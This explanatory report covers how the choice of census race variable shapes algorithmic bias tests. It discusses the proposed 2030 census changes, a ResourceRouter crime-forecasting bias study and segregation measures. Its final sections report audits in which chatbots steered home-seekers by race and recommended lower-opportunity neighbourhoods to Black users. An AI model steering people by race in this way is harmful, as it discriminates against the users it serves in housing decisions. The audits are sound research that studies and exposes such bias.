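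The figure for Black residents falls because the 20 who are both Hispanic and Black no longer count as Black alone. Some people who commented on the revision feared a larger loss because many Afro-Latinos might tick only "Hispanic or Latino". According to the Office of Management and Budget, the 2015 test found no significant difference in the number of Afro-Latinos, and the estimate was slightly higher when the combined question had detailed boxes. In interviews, however, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only the Hispanic box on the combined form, although they had ticked both Hispanic and Black when they signed up. The test is more reliable for national totals, but the count could still fall in particular neighbourhoods.

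The revision also requires agencies to collect more detail by default, such as whether a Hispanic person is Mexican or Cuban. An agency can ask for an exemption if the benefit wouldn't justify the burden or the risk to privacy. Extra boxes within a group don't have to change the group's total, and they would let evaluators build narrower variables, at least for areas with large enough samples. They would also give the Bureau many more answers to code. In a public comment, the League of Women Voters and others said they expected the number of people with more than one race or ethnicity to rise, and urged the Bureau to state clearly when its procedures were the likely cause.

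### The 2027 survey keeps the old questions

Agencies originally had until 28 March 2029 to adopt the new standard. In November 2024 the Census Bureau decided to introduce the combined question in the 2027 ACS, and its *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) announced plans for tools to link figures collected under the old and new standards.

OMB then extended the timetable twice. In September 2025 it moved the deadline for changing the questions to 28 September 2029 and gave agencies until March 2026 to publish their plans. In March 2026 it extended the deadline for the plans by another year but kept the 2029 deadline. The Congressional Research Service still lists the original date of March 2029, but the Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force cites OMB's bulletin for the later one.

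The Bureau was still proposing the combined question for the 2027 survey in a Federal Register notice in December 2025. Its follow-up notice of 14 May 2026 omitted the question without explanation, as The Census Project's *Follow-up FRN on the ACS and Puerto Rico Community Survey* (2026) pointed out. The Bureau gave its decision in a supporting document, which Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) dates to 11 May, writing that it "will use the 1997 standards" in the survey.

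Its stated reason was that OMB had given agencies more time to write their plans, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). This reason is weak. The Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force replied that a later deadline for plans did not change the deadline for collecting the data, and the Bureau had already weighed the costs and risks before choosing 2027.

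Critics suspect a political motive. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russ Vought, attacked SPD 15 in a document published two weeks after the decision, arguing that finer racial categories support diversity programmes and racially drawn voting districts. OMB did not answer when Talking Points Memo asked about the document, so a connection between it and the decision remains unproven.

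The delay does help evaluators in one way, because the five-year releases from 2020–2024 to 2023–2027 should all use the same questions, which will make their race variables easier to compare. If the Bureau introduced the combined question in 2028, every release from 2024–2028 to 2027–2031 would mix answers to the old and new questions, and the first release based only on the new question would cover 2028–2032. With a 2027 start, that first release would have covered 2027–2031, which includes the 2030 census.

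### The proposal to stop asking in 2030

On 10 September 2026 the Census Bureau published a proposed rule that would remove race and ethnicity from the 2030 census form. The rule would also exclude non-citizens without green cards from the count that determines each state's seats in Congress.

The rule does not appear to cover the ACS. According to its summary in the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the restrictions apply to the census "short-form questionnaire" and to "any other questionnaire used for the enumeration of the population". The ACS samples the population instead of enumerating it, and it replaced the long form, not the short form. Contreras also reports that the Bureau could keep asking about race in the ACS. The summary doesn't mention the ACS, so its exemption is an inference from the wording.

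The government argues mainly on constitutional grounds that the census exists to divide congressional seats among the states, and that a count for this purpose should be "colorblind". According to *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* (Schneider, 2026), the government also argues that race questions put people's privacy at risk and that more people would respond if the form left them out. The Bureau expects to rely more on records the government already holds.

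Census data have many uses besides dividing seats among states, which doesn't require knowing residents' races. The ACLU (2026) objects that the change would remove data needed to enforce the Voting Rights Act and other civil rights laws. The Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) warns of "significant costs and huge risk" for industries that depend on market research. Civil rights advocates also object to the use of records, because officials would have more power to decide what race people are.

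Schneider points out that, a few months earlier, the administration had banned the privacy protections used for the 2020 census in favour of older methods that include withholding data. That ban is hard to reconcile with the privacy argument. If the Bureau withheld figures for small areas in 2030, evaluators could lose some of the neighbourhood data they need even if the race questions survived.

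The rule was still a proposal on 13 November 2026, when The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) described the response. The public had filed nearly 150,000 comments by the 2 November deadline. Most opposed the rule, although 45 House Republicans wrote in support. People who feel strongly are more likely to comment, so the total is a poor measure of public opinion. The Bureau is due to send Congress its list of question topics by 1 April 2027. Congress has the final say, courts may intervene, and a new administration could reverse the change after taking office in January 2029.

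### What an evaluator would lose

The most obvious loss would be race counts for individual blocks. The ACS has no published figures for areas that small and could hardly produce them, because a typical inhabited block has 23 residents in perhaps nine homes, and the survey would select about one of those homes on average over five years. The Markup's finding about the Hispanic blocks in Northridge depended on census counts, so nobody could repeat that analysis with new data after 2030.

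Evaluators would lose the only tract-level figures without sampling error, and would have to accept margins of error of about ten percentage points on a group's share of the population in many tracts. The ACS might also become less accurate, because the Bureau weights responses so that their totals match its population estimates for each race and for Hispanic people, and those estimates start from the previous census. Evaluators who guess individuals' races from their surnames would have a related problem, since the standard surname tables come from census answers.

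The ACS would probably remain the main source. It samples about 3.54 million US addresses a year, according to the Census Bureau's *The American Community Survey and the Puerto Rico Community Survey*. That is plenty for comparing cities or large districts, and an evaluator could still calculate every race variable from it.

The Bureau might also fill the gap with government records, which it already combines to work out people's race for some purposes. According to Contreras, the proposal does not say whether it would do so in the 2030 census. The method could make a large difference, as it does in the population estimates, which give Miami-Dade County such a low non-white share. *Building an Equitable Future Through Data Disaggregation* explains that for those estimates the Bureau assigns a race to Latinos who chose "some other race" or skipped the question, and counts most of them as white.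 An evaluator using race data from records would need to know the Bureau's rules before relying on any variable that separates white Hispanic residents from the rest.

The 2020 counts would stay available, but they would be the latest full count of race until at least 2040. An evaluator testing a system in 2035 could use them to see who lived on a block 15 years earlier, but would need other evidence that the same groups still lived there.

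## What happened when one crime-forecasting system was tested against four race variables?

Even when the census questions stay the same, the choice of race variable can change the result of a bias test. In January 2024, Einarsson and colleagues published a study of ResourceRouter, a crime-forecasting system, in four unnamed US cities. They checked how closely each of the system's inputs tracked four race variables: white alone, non-white, Hispanic and Black alone. Inputs that looked racially biased under one variable often looked harmless under another, and the variable that raised the most concern differed between cities.

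### The system and its testers

ResourceRouter, owned by the police technology company SoundThinking, picks places for officers to patrol on each shift, as PredPol does. According to Sankin (2023), PredPol's maker was due to close at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking was acquiring many of its assets. Race is not among ResourceRouter's inputs, which number about 150 and include past crimes nearby, the distance to bus stops and motorways, median rent, the weather and the brightness of the moon.

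SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Crime Modelling Policy* (2023) excludes most drug, prostitution and nuisance offences from the forecasts. Records of these crimes partly reflect where officers already patrol, so a model trained on them could keep sending officers back to the same areas. Excluding them is a sensible precaution against biased crime records, but it doesn't address inputs such as rent that may act as proxies for race.

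Two of the study's five authors, Simen Oestmo and Lester Wollman, worked for SoundThinking, which had an interest in showing that it could remove biased inputs without making its forecasts worse. The other three were Alexander Einarsson, a doctoral student at Northwestern University, and the philosophers Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins. The authors published their code and detailed results, so outsiders can check much of the work. But they didn't name the cities, so nobody else can repeat the test.

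The study applied an idea from Purves and Jenkins (2023), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management*. They argued that removing every input that correlates with race would ruin a model's predictions. Instead, they wrote, developers should remove the correlated inputs that add little accuracy and be ready to defend the rest to residents of the patrolled areas.

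### How did the researchers decide which inputs to remove?

The researchers divided each city into squares 250 metres across. The model estimated the risk of one type of crime, such as burglary, in each square during each police shift. It used calls to the police as a stand-in for crimes. The researchers held back the last six months of data to test its accuracy.

The race variables came from the 2017–2021 ACS, which mixes the Census Bureau's old and new race coding. The paper describes the figures as tract-level, but the published code downloads them for block groups, where estimates have larger margins of error.

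For each race variable, the code goes through these steps:

1. Train the model on all its inputs, and record each input's "gain", which is its share of the total improvement in the model's predictions.
2. Calculate the correlation between each input and the race variable.
3. Remove every input that has a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction and a gain below 0.1, then retrain the model. This is the first cut.
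4. Give each remaining input a bias score based on its gain and correlation. Remove any input that scores above a chosen tolerance, and retrain.
5. Repeat step 4 until no input scores above the tolerance, accuracy falls by more than 10%, or the model has been through five rounds.

According to the paper's methods section, the researchers removed inputs with a gain *above* 0.1 in the first cut, but the code removes those with a gain *below* 0.1. The code is probably right, because its label for the step is "Remove high cor low gain" and Purves and Jenkins had recommended dropping inputs that contribute little. With about 150 inputs, the average gain is less than 0.01, so the rule in the methods section would hardly ever remove anything.

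The correlations have a similar problem. The paper specifies Spearman correlation, but the code uses R's standard correlation function without choosing a method, and that function defaults to Pearson correlation. The published results don't show whether the difference mattered.

If g is an input's gain and r is its correlation with the race variable, its bias score is:

bias score = (ln(2 + 10gr + 20gr³) − 0.69) ÷ 2

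An input with a gain of 0.08 and a correlation of 0.4 scores about 0.10. The researchers used tolerances of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3, so they would remove this input only under the strictest one. If its gain were 0.01, its score would be about 0.015 and they would keep it under all three. The rule therefore allows inputs that are moderately correlated with race if they have little influence on the forecasts.

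The tolerance matters a great deal. In the five sets of runs with a tolerance of 0.3, nothing was left to remove after the first cut. The researchers varied the tolerance partly to reflect how costly different crimes are to society, but they concede they found no satisfactory way to do this.

Training involves some randomness, so the researchers repeated most sets of runs ten times. They report 2,804 training runs. That total counts some models more than once, because the code trains one starting model per repetition and records it separately for each of the four race variables. There were at most 2,150 distinct models.

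The authors also argue that five rounds of removal are nearly always enough, since only 114 of the 2,804 runs reached the fifth. It is better to compare those 114 with the 322 runs that entered the first round. More than a third of the 322 reached the fifth round and stopped there, possibly with inputs still above the tolerance.

### Which inputs did each variable flag?

The four cities had very different populations:

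| City | White alone | Non-white | Hispanic | Black alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, West | 44.9% | 57.0% | 53.0% | 5.1% |
| B, Midwest | 54.0% | 47.7% | 16.6% | 22.5% |
| C, Southeast | 75.9% | 26.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| D, Northeast | 50.3% | 52.9% | 26.6% | 15.3% |

The researchers modelled burglary in three of them. The paper lists the inputs with correlations above 0.5 for each crime but combines the cities. It is still possible to separate the burglary results, because the assault figures come only from the Southeast city and those for theft from vehicles only from the Northeast city. If the same inputs passed 0.5 in those cities' burglary models, the remaining ones must belong to the West city:

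| City | White alone | Non-white | Black alone | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Southeast | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Northeast | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

An evaluator who tested only the Hispanic share would have found no cause for concern in the Southeast city, and the same is true of testing only the Black share in the Northeast city. An evaluator who tested only the non-white share would have found no cause for concern in the West city, even though most of its residents were Hispanic and four inputs were strongly correlated with the Hispanic share.

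In the Southeast city, the six inputs that tracked the Black share were two measures of poverty, median rent, the percentage of homes rented, and the distances to the nearest motorway and motorway ramp. Purves and Jenkins mention that highway routing often had a disparate impact on minority communities, which may help explain the last two. Testing against the white-alone and non-white variables also flagged median household income and the square's column on the map. The column shows only how far east or west a square is, so the city's white and non-white residents must have been concentrated towards opposite sides.

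In the Northeast city, the inputs that tracked the Hispanic share were mostly about crowding and housing. They included population density, the density of homes and of rented homes, and median household income. In the West city, the inputs that tracked the Hispanic share were median age, median household income, the poverty rate and the square's row on the map.

The researchers tested 19 census inputs, but 9 of them were not in the system that police used. The researchers had added those 9 to give their method more to remove. Without them, testing against the Black share would have flagged four inputs in the Southeast city instead of six, and none in the West city.

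The results also depended on the crime. In the Northeast city, housing density was strongly correlated with the Hispanic share in the model for theft from vehicles but not in the one for gunfire. Across the three cities with gunfire models, testing against the Hispanic share flagged inputs 20 times, while testing against the Black share flagged them only 3 times. The inputs flagged in the Hispanic test included bus stops, credit unions and railway bridges, which few people would think to check for racial bias. Purves and Jenkins had already reported surprising correlations between race and the locations of railway bridges and public schools, and warned that the strength of such correlations often varies by city or neighbourhood.

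### Do the accuracy figures tell the same story?

The researchers measured accuracy with a statistic called AUC. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen square and shift in which a crime happened than to one in which none did. A model that guessed at random would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. These are the average scores for burglary before and after the first cut:

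| City | All inputs | After cut for white alone | After cut for non-white | After cut for Black alone | After cut for Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.9169 | 0.9169 | 0.9169 | 0.9166 | 0.9175 |
| Southeast | 0.8937 | 0.8928 | 0.8944 | 0.8960 | 0.8937 |
| Northeast | 0.8420 | 0.8436 | 0.8453 | 0.8420 | 0.8340 |

In the Southeast city, the score changes when the race variable is the Black share but not when it is the Hispanic share. In the Northeast city, the reverse is true. This holds for every crime the researchers modelled in the two cities.

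An unchanged score presumably means that the first cut removed nothing. The paper doesn't list what each run removed, but the inference is fairly safe. The code copies the old score when there is nothing to remove, and retraining on fewer inputs would almost certainly change at least the fourth decimal place. The unchanged scores also fall exactly where the earlier table has a zero.

The paper lists no inputs strongly correlated with the Hispanic share in any robbery model, yet the West city's robbery scores changed after the first cut for that variable. The published list of correlations therefore seems incomplete.

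### Four variables or three?

White alone and non-white flagged the same inputs for every crime, as expected, because the two shares should add up to 100%. An input with a correlation of 0.6 with one should have a correlation of −0.6 with the other, and the first cut ignores the sign. At that stage the study in effect tested three race variables, and an evaluator who had already used non-white would learn nothing by adding white alone.

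The later rounds can remove different inputs for the non-white share than for white alone, because the bias score depends on the sign of the correlation. The input with a gain of 0.08 and a correlation of 0.4 scored 0.10. With a correlation of −0.4 it would score −0.12, and no negative score can exceed the tolerance. The later rounds therefore remove only inputs that rise with the share being tested. In the Midwest city's gunfire models, at the strictest tolerance, some runs went through all five rounds for the non-white share, while no run removed anything after the first cut for white alone.

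This looks like a serious flaw. Median income might fall as the Hispanic share rises, and a model could use low income to send patrols to Hispanic neighbourhoods as easily as a high poverty rate. The later rounds would remove the poverty rate but not income. The first cut would remove income only if its correlation was strong and its gain was low, so the inputs most likely to be missed are influential ones. Ignoring the correlation's sign in the later rounds as well could fix this.

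### Did the code count some people twice?

To calculate the non-white share, the code adds up eight columns of ACS table B02001, which classifies people by race but not by Hispanic origin. The first five columns count people who reported a single race other than white, with one column for each race. According to Census Reporter, the other three are the total for "Two or More Races" and the two subgroups that make up that total, so the code seems to count every multiracial resident twice. The authors may have mistaken the subgroups for separate categories, since their list of variables includes the same eight columns and the code names the last one "threeraces".

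Suppose an area has 1,000 residents, of whom 500 are white alone, 300 reported one race other than white, and 200 are multiracial. The true non-white share is 50%, but the code would count the multiracial residents twice and get 70%.

The error could also put areas in the wrong order. Suppose a second area has 1,000 residents, of whom 400 are white alone and 50 are multiracial. Its true non-white share is 60%, but the code would calculate it as 65%. The first area would appear to have the higher non-white share when its share is actually lower.

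This is based on a reading of the published code, and the problem's effect on the study's results is unknown. The effect may have been small in the first cut, because the calculation for white alone doesn't have this problem and flagged the same inputs, but the later rounds can't be checked this way.

There is a related problem in the paper's table of city populations, where the white-alone and non-white shares add up to between 101.7% and 103.2% instead of 100%. Counting all multiracial residents twice would probably have produced a larger excess, since about 10% of Americans reported two or more races in 2020. The authors may have calculated the city figures in a different way.

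### Accuracy hardly changed

The authors' main finding was that they could remove inputs correlated with race and keep the forecasts about as accurate as before. These are some of the cases that went through all five rounds, at the strictest tolerance:

| City and crime | Race variable | All inputs | After first cut | After round five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, gunfire | Hispanic | 0.723 | 0.725 | 0.719 |
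| Midwest, gunfire | Black alone | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.827 |
| Southeast, violent crime | Black alone | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| Northeast, burglary | Hispanic | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.836 |
| Northeast, motor vehicle theft | Hispanic | 0.866 | 0.862 | 0.871 |

Most of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. In the Southeast city, the burglary model's score varied between 0.879 and 0.901 over ten runs with the same inputs. The fall for burglary in the Northeast city may be real, because it is more than twice its standard error, but it is less than one percentage point. The largest falls were for robbery in the West city, where the first cut of inputs correlated with the Black share reduced the average score from 0.907 to 0.887. One run scored 0.861 in a later round, which was still well within the 10% limit.

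Most squares have no crime on most shifts, so a model can score well largely by giving low risks to places where crime is rare. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of the forecasts came true.

The researchers attribute the stable scores to redundancy among the 150 inputs, many of which contain much the same information. When they removed median rent, for example, the model could rely more on household income or past crimes. A system with only a few inputs would probably lose more accuracy.

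### Would police patrol different places?

Redundancy is also the main reason to doubt that the method makes patrols fairer. Suppose a model sends officers to 20 squares that have both high poverty and many calls to the police. If the researchers remove poverty, the model can use the calls to pick the same 20 squares. It would be just as accurate with one less suspicious input, but it would still send patrols to the same people.

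The authors acknowledge this possibility. They suggest that removing many correlated inputs in several rounds makes it less likely, but they don't show that it does. The code records each input's correlation with the race variables, the inputs removed and the model's accuracy. It doesn't record the locations of the forecasts before and after the inputs were removed, or who lived there.

It is surprising that the study did not check the forecasts for racial bias, since Purves and Jenkins had recommended that developers check a model's outputs for it. The researchers could have compared the number of forecasts in each area with its Hispanic, Black and white shares, as The Markup did for PredPol, and repeated the comparison after removing the inputs. Without that comparison, the study shows that a company can remove inputs with little downside, but not that doing so would reduce patrols for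 anyone.

The authors also question whether a correlation with race is always a fault. They argue that if the best available evidence shows that crime is concentrated in places where one group lives, it would be a mistake to discard crime data merely because they correlate with race. Purves and Jenkins had defined bias as predicting crime in some places out of proportion to the true crime rate there. Under that definition, an input could correlate strongly with race and introduce no bias.

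Nobody knows the true crime rate. ResourceRouter relies on calls to the police, and Purves and Jenkins point out that people who trust the police may be more willing to call them. A neighbourhood with many calls could therefore have more crime or only more trust. This matters for the study because some of the inputs that tracked race were crime figures. In one set of motor vehicle theft models, two measures of the past year's thefts had correlations above 0.5 with the Hispanic share. Whether a developer should remove them depends on whether the recorded thefts reflect real differences in crime, which the correlations don't show.

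### Does the study show that each city needs its own variable?

Einarsson and colleagues argue for choosing race variables locally, citing the sizes of different groups and historical factors such as redlining. They expect Hispanic residents to be the main concern in bias testing in some Southwestern cities, and Black residents in the Southeast. They add that developers need to know about a city's past and present population and the crime they are modelling before choosing.

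The results fit this argument in part. Testing against the Hispanic share flagged the most burglary inputs in the West city. In the Southeast city, testing against the Black share flagged six and testing against the Hispanic share flagged none. Group size would have been a poor predictor of the Southeast result, since that city was 9% Black and 6% Hispanic. In the Northeast city, where both groups were larger, someone might reasonably have chosen the Black share and found nothing in the first cut.

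The study better supports the weaker claim that one variable is not enough. The number of inputs that a variable flags shows how closely where a group lives correlates with factors such as rent and poverty, but not which group the police treat unfairly. The researchers also didn't use local knowledge to choose a variable for each city. They ran the same four in every city, and could not have seen that the results differed otherwise.

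## How does a city's population change what each variable can detect?

ResourceRouter's inputs tracked the Hispanic share in one city and the Black share in another, although the researchers used the same method in both. Such differences can arise from who lives in a city and where. If a group is small or evenly spread, a test has little to detect. If two groups live in the same neighbourhoods, a test may detect a disparity without showing which group it affects. If a system treats two groups in opposite ways, a variable that combines them may show no disparity.

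### How opposite effects cancel

Imagine a city of five tracts with equal populations, where software gives each tract a score and police patrol the high-scoring ones most:

| Tract | Black | Hispanic | White, not Hispanic | Minority share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 20% | 80% | 9 |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 8 |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 20% | 5 |
| 4 | 15% | 65% | 20% | 80% | 2 |
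| 5 | 10% | 70% | 20% | 80% | 1 |

The score's Pearson correlation is +0.87 with the Black share, −0.91 with the Hispanic share, and exactly 0 with the minority share. An evaluator who tested only the minority share would conclude that the scores were unrelated to race, although the Black tracts have the highest scores and the Hispanic tracts the lowest.

The reason lies in the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be above their averages in the same places. The average Black share is 32% and the average score is 5. Tract 1 is 38 points above the first average and 4 above the second, and 38 × 4 is 152. The same calculation gives 84, 0, 51 and 88 for the other tracts, so the total is +375. For the Hispanic share, the products are −104, −48, 0, −87 and −136, which add up to −375. (Dividing these totals by the number of tracts would give the covariances themselves.)

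The minority share here is the Black share plus the Hispanic share, so its total is 375 − 375, or 0. A correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so the correlation is also 0. Switching to the white share wouldn't help, because it is 100% minus the minority share. Spearman correlation wouldn't help either, because it is also 0 for the minority share.

Combining Black and Hispanic residents into one group can also hide disparities when we test for demographic parity. If we divide each tract's score among groups according to their share of its residents, Black residents get 47% of the total but are 32% of the city. Hispanic residents get 21% and are 36%. Together they get 68% and are 68% of the city, so there appears to be no disparity.

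One remedy is to include the Black and Hispanic shares as separate variables in the same regression. In this city, a tract's estimated score rises by 0.58 when Black residents replace white residents as 10 percentage points of its population, and falls by 0.75 when Hispanic residents do. The regression with both shares explains more than 99% of the variation in scores, while one using only their sum explains none.

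Real effects seldom cancel so exactly, but they can partly cancel. In Fresno, California, The Markup estimated that the block groups PredPol targeted most were 4.5% Black, 45.0% Hispanic and 3.8% Asian, compared with 2.1%, 39.4% and 7.3% in the city overall. Adding the three groups together gives an excess of 4.5 points, compared with 8 points for Black and Hispanic residents alone. A variable that combined only Black and Asian residents would show a shortfall, even though the Black share in the targeted block groups was more than twice the citywide share. These differences are rough because The Markup used low-end population estimates and its listed shares for Fresno don't add up to 100%.

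### Why an evenly spread group is hard to test

Suppose that a tract's score rises by 1 point for every 10-point increase in a group's share, and that unrelated factors also move scores, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 2 points. The correlation then depends on how much the group's share varies between tracts:

correlation = b × s ÷ √(b² × s² + e²)

Suppose each percentage point in a group's share of the population raises the software's output by 0.1, and everything else gives the output a standard deviation of 2. If the group's share has a standard deviation of 20 points, its correlation with the output is 0.71. If the share's standard deviation is only 2 points, the correlation is 0.10, although the software responds to the group's share just as strongly.

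A correlation of 0.71 is statistically significant at the 5% level with about 8 tracts, but a correlation of 0.10 needs nearly 400. If the share has a survey margin of error of 6 points, as it did for non-Hispanic Black residents in the earlier imaginary tract, the correlation of 0.10 would shrink to about 0.05. The evaluator would then need more than 1,500 tracts, which few cities have.

In a city with fewer areas, a correlation has to be stronger to be significant. The Markup had 2,515 block groups for Los Angeles but only 13 for Jacksonville, Texas, so a correlation would have to be above about 0.55 to be significant in Jacksonville, compared with 0.04 in Los Angeles. The true thresholds are probably higher, because neighbouring block groups tend to be similar and so provide less information than independent ones. The Markup also suggested that large differences in segregation between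 places may explain why its correlations varied so much.

A small group can be easy to test if its members are concentrated in certain areas. In Portage, Michigan, the Black share of the most-targeted block groups was at least seven times that of the city, so the city's Black share can't have been much above 14%. Black residents were still concentrated enough for the disparity to be obvious. A very large group can be hard to test because its share may be high almost everywhere.

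### Groups that live together or apart

In the five-tract city, the Black and Hispanic shares have a correlation of −0.60. Suppose new software gave each tract a score exactly proportional to its Black share, without using its Hispanic share. The scores would have a correlation of −0.60 with the Hispanic share, and an evaluator who tested only that share might report that the software favoured Hispanic areas.

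Suppose that the Black and Hispanic shares rose together across a city's tracts, with a correlation of 0.9. The same software would have a correlation of 0.9 with the Hispanic share and seem biased against Hispanic areas. Any of the three variables (Black, Hispanic or minority share) would reveal a problem in this city but not its source. Regression would help less than before, because the uncertainty in each group's estimated effect would be about 2.3 times what it would be if the shares were unrelated.

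The distinction matters most to an evaluator who wants to know how the disparity arose or whether removing an input such as median rent would fix it.

### Measuring how separate two groups are

The usual measure of segregation is the index of dissimilarity. According to Detroit1701's *Distribution of Metropolitan Black, Hispanic and Asian Populations*, it would be 100 if everyone lived in areas made up only of their own group, and close to 0 if people lived in places chosen at random. To calculate it, an evaluator finds the absolute difference between the percentage of the city's Black residents who live in a given tract and the percentage of its white residents who live there. The index is half the sum of these differences across all tracts. It is also the percentage of either group who would have to move for both groups to be distributed the same way.

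In the five-tract city, the index is 56 between Black and white residents, 50 between Hispanic and white residents, and 65 between Black and Hispanic residents. Published rankings often compare each group only with white residents, so they would not show the separation between Black and Hispanic residents that makes the minority share useless here.

The index also takes no account of a group's size. Two hundred people who all live on one street would score close to 100, but might make up too little of any tract to affect a correlation. An evaluator who wants to know how much a share varies can use a different measure, the average share of a group's own members in the neighbourhoods where they live. In metropolitan Phoenix, white people were 56% of the population, but the average white resident's neighbourhood was 69% white, according to Brookings' *Neighborhood segregation persists for Black,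 Latino or Hispanic, and Asian Americans*. The standard deviation of the white share follows from those two figures:

standard deviation = √((0.69 − 0.56) × 0.56) = 0.27

The white and minority shares each typically differed from their averages by about 27 points. That is plenty of variation for a test to use, but it doesn't show which minority group lives where.

### Detroit, San Antonio and Honolulu

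These three cities have very different populations:

| City | Main groups | Segregation from white residents in the metropolitan area | Most useful starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | 75% non-Hispanic Black, 11% non-Hispanic white | Black–white index of 86.7 in 2000 | Black share |
| San Antonio | About 64% Hispanic, 23% non-Hispanic white, 7% Black | Black–white and Hispanic–white indexes both in the 40s in 2010 | Hispanic share, with Black share reported separately |
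| Honolulu | About half Asian, 2% Black | Lowest of any US metropolitan area for both Black and Hispanic residents | Asian and Pacific Islander shares |

The Detroit percentages come from Data USA's *Detroit, MI*, which lists 479,000 non-Hispanic Black and 69,300 non-Hispanic white residents out of 639,000. The index comes from CensusScope's *US Metro Areas Ranked by White/Black Dissimilarity Index*, where Detroit ranked second, ahead of New York at 84.3 and Chicago at 83.6. The current index is probably lower, since Brookings (2022) found modest declines in segregation for Black and Hispanic residents in the 2010s, though the declines varied widely between metropolitan areas.

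Detroit's segregation index has to be used with care because it covers the suburbs too. Black people were about 23% of the metropolitan area in 2000, so much of the segregation was between the city and its suburbs. The Black share would be more useful for detecting bias in an insurer's prices across the region than in software that directs patrols only within the city, since most of the city's tracts have many Black residents. The minority share would be even less useful within the city. It is 89% citywide, and it doesn't distinguish a mostly Hispanic tract in southwest Detroit from a mostly Black one elsewhere.

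In San Antonio, Hispanic people make up more than four-fifths of the minority population. The Hispanic share and the minority share should therefore rank most tracts in a similar order, so testing both adds little. When an evaluator combines groups, the group whose share varies most between tracts has the most influence on the correlation. A system could therefore treat San Antonio's Black neighbourhoods badly without changing the result for the minority share much.

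Honolulu's Black population is small and, according to the segregation ranking in The Hill's *America is diversifying, but Rust Belt cities lag*, well integrated by US standards. In a city that is 2% Black, the standard deviation of the Black share across tracts would be only 14 percentage points even if every Black resident lived in an all-Black tract. Honolulu's must be far smaller, so finding no correlation with the Black share there would be almost no evidence that a system was fair. The Asian and Pacific Islander shares should vary more, but many residents report several races, which makes the choice between "alone" and "in combination" especially important.

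### How chatbots steered home-seekers in four cities

Samad and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that results depend on both the city and the group. They asked seven chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to suggest five ZIP codes for a home buyer who was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race.

The simplest prompt gave no further information about the buyer. Another added one of four sets of preferences, such as a quiet area with good schools, and a third also told the chatbot to infer the buyer's priorities. The researchers ran each combination 20 times per chatbot in New York, Chicago, Houston and Los Angeles, collecting 20,160 responses. They calculated the Spearman correlation between how often a chatbot recommended a ZIP code to buyers of one group and that group's share of the ZIP code's residents.

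Each chatbot could have one significant correlation per prompt, so the maximum in each cell of this table is 21. "Towards" means that the chatbot favoured areas with more of the buyer's own group, and "away" means the reverse:

| City | Black buyers | Hispanic buyers | White buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 4 towards | 2 towards, 3 away | 6 towards |
| Chicago | 5 towards | 2 towards | 5 towards, 1 away |
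| Houston | 1 towards, 2 away | 7 away | 8 towards |
| Los Angeles | 7 towards | 3 towards | 7 towards |

Testing only Black buyers would show steering towards Black areas in three cities and a mixed result in Houston. Testing only Hispanic buyers would show the strongest pattern in Houston, but in the opposite direction. In New York, the result for Hispanic buyers depended on the prompt. Grok 2 had a correlation of +0.40 when the prompt gave only the buyer's ethnicity and −0.41 when it also gave their preferences.

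The general pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because the table contains 63 significant results, and 252 tests would produce only about 13 if the chatbots did no steering. Some individual results are fragile, however. The largest correlation, 0.90 for Mistral Large and Black buyers in Los Angeles, has a p-value of 0.002, which implies that it is based on only about eight ZIP codes. Los Angeles has far more, so the researchers probably included only ZIP codes that a chatbot recommended at least once. If so, the test omits the areas that a chatbot never suggested, where steering may be most severe.

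A correlation for one group of buyers also doesn't prove steering. If a chatbot recommended the same mostly white ZIP codes to everyone in Houston, its recommendations to Hispanic buyers would correlate negatively with the Hispanic share, even though it treated all buyers the same. The researchers included buyers of unstated race, but their main tables don't compare the other groups with them. The seven "away" results in Houston could therefore reflect steering, a general preference for white areas, or both.

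The other odd result from Houston is that some recommendations steered Black buyers towards white areas but not significantly away from Black ones. This may be because the groups' shares of an area's population add up to 100%, so a higher white share can be offset by a lower Hispanic or Asian share, without a significant drop in the Black share. Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification in Houston may have weakened the usual links between race, opportunity and place, but they didn't test this.

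Samad and colleagues build on an earlier audit of GPT-4, *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024). They report that the audit found GPT-4 steered Black and white people towards areas where their own group was the majority, particularly in more segregated cities. GPT-4 may have steered people more in those cities, or steering may have been easier to detect there because neighbourhoods differed more.

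### Tests that leave out the largest group

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) adapted the same audit to check whether a language model's answers to questionnaires about racist attitudes predict its behaviour. The prompts described a Black or white person moving to one of ten large cities where most residents belong to minority groups, and asked for five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. The cities were New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Houston, Phoenix, Philadelphia, San Antonio, San Diego, Dallas and San Jose.

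An "opportunity index" scores each neighbourhood by adding up seven standardised census measures, such as income, rent and unemployment. Of the 16 models tested on this task, 15 clearly recommended lower-scoring neighbourhoods to Black users than to white users, with average gaps of 0.86 to 3.21 points. The other model, the very small Gemma 3 1B, had a gap of only 0.01.

This test doesn't need a large local Black population because the prompt states the user's race. The comparison between Black and white users is as clear in San Antonio as in Philadelphia. But the test doesn't measure how the models treat Hispanic users, who would be the majority in San Antonio. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they included only two racial categories.

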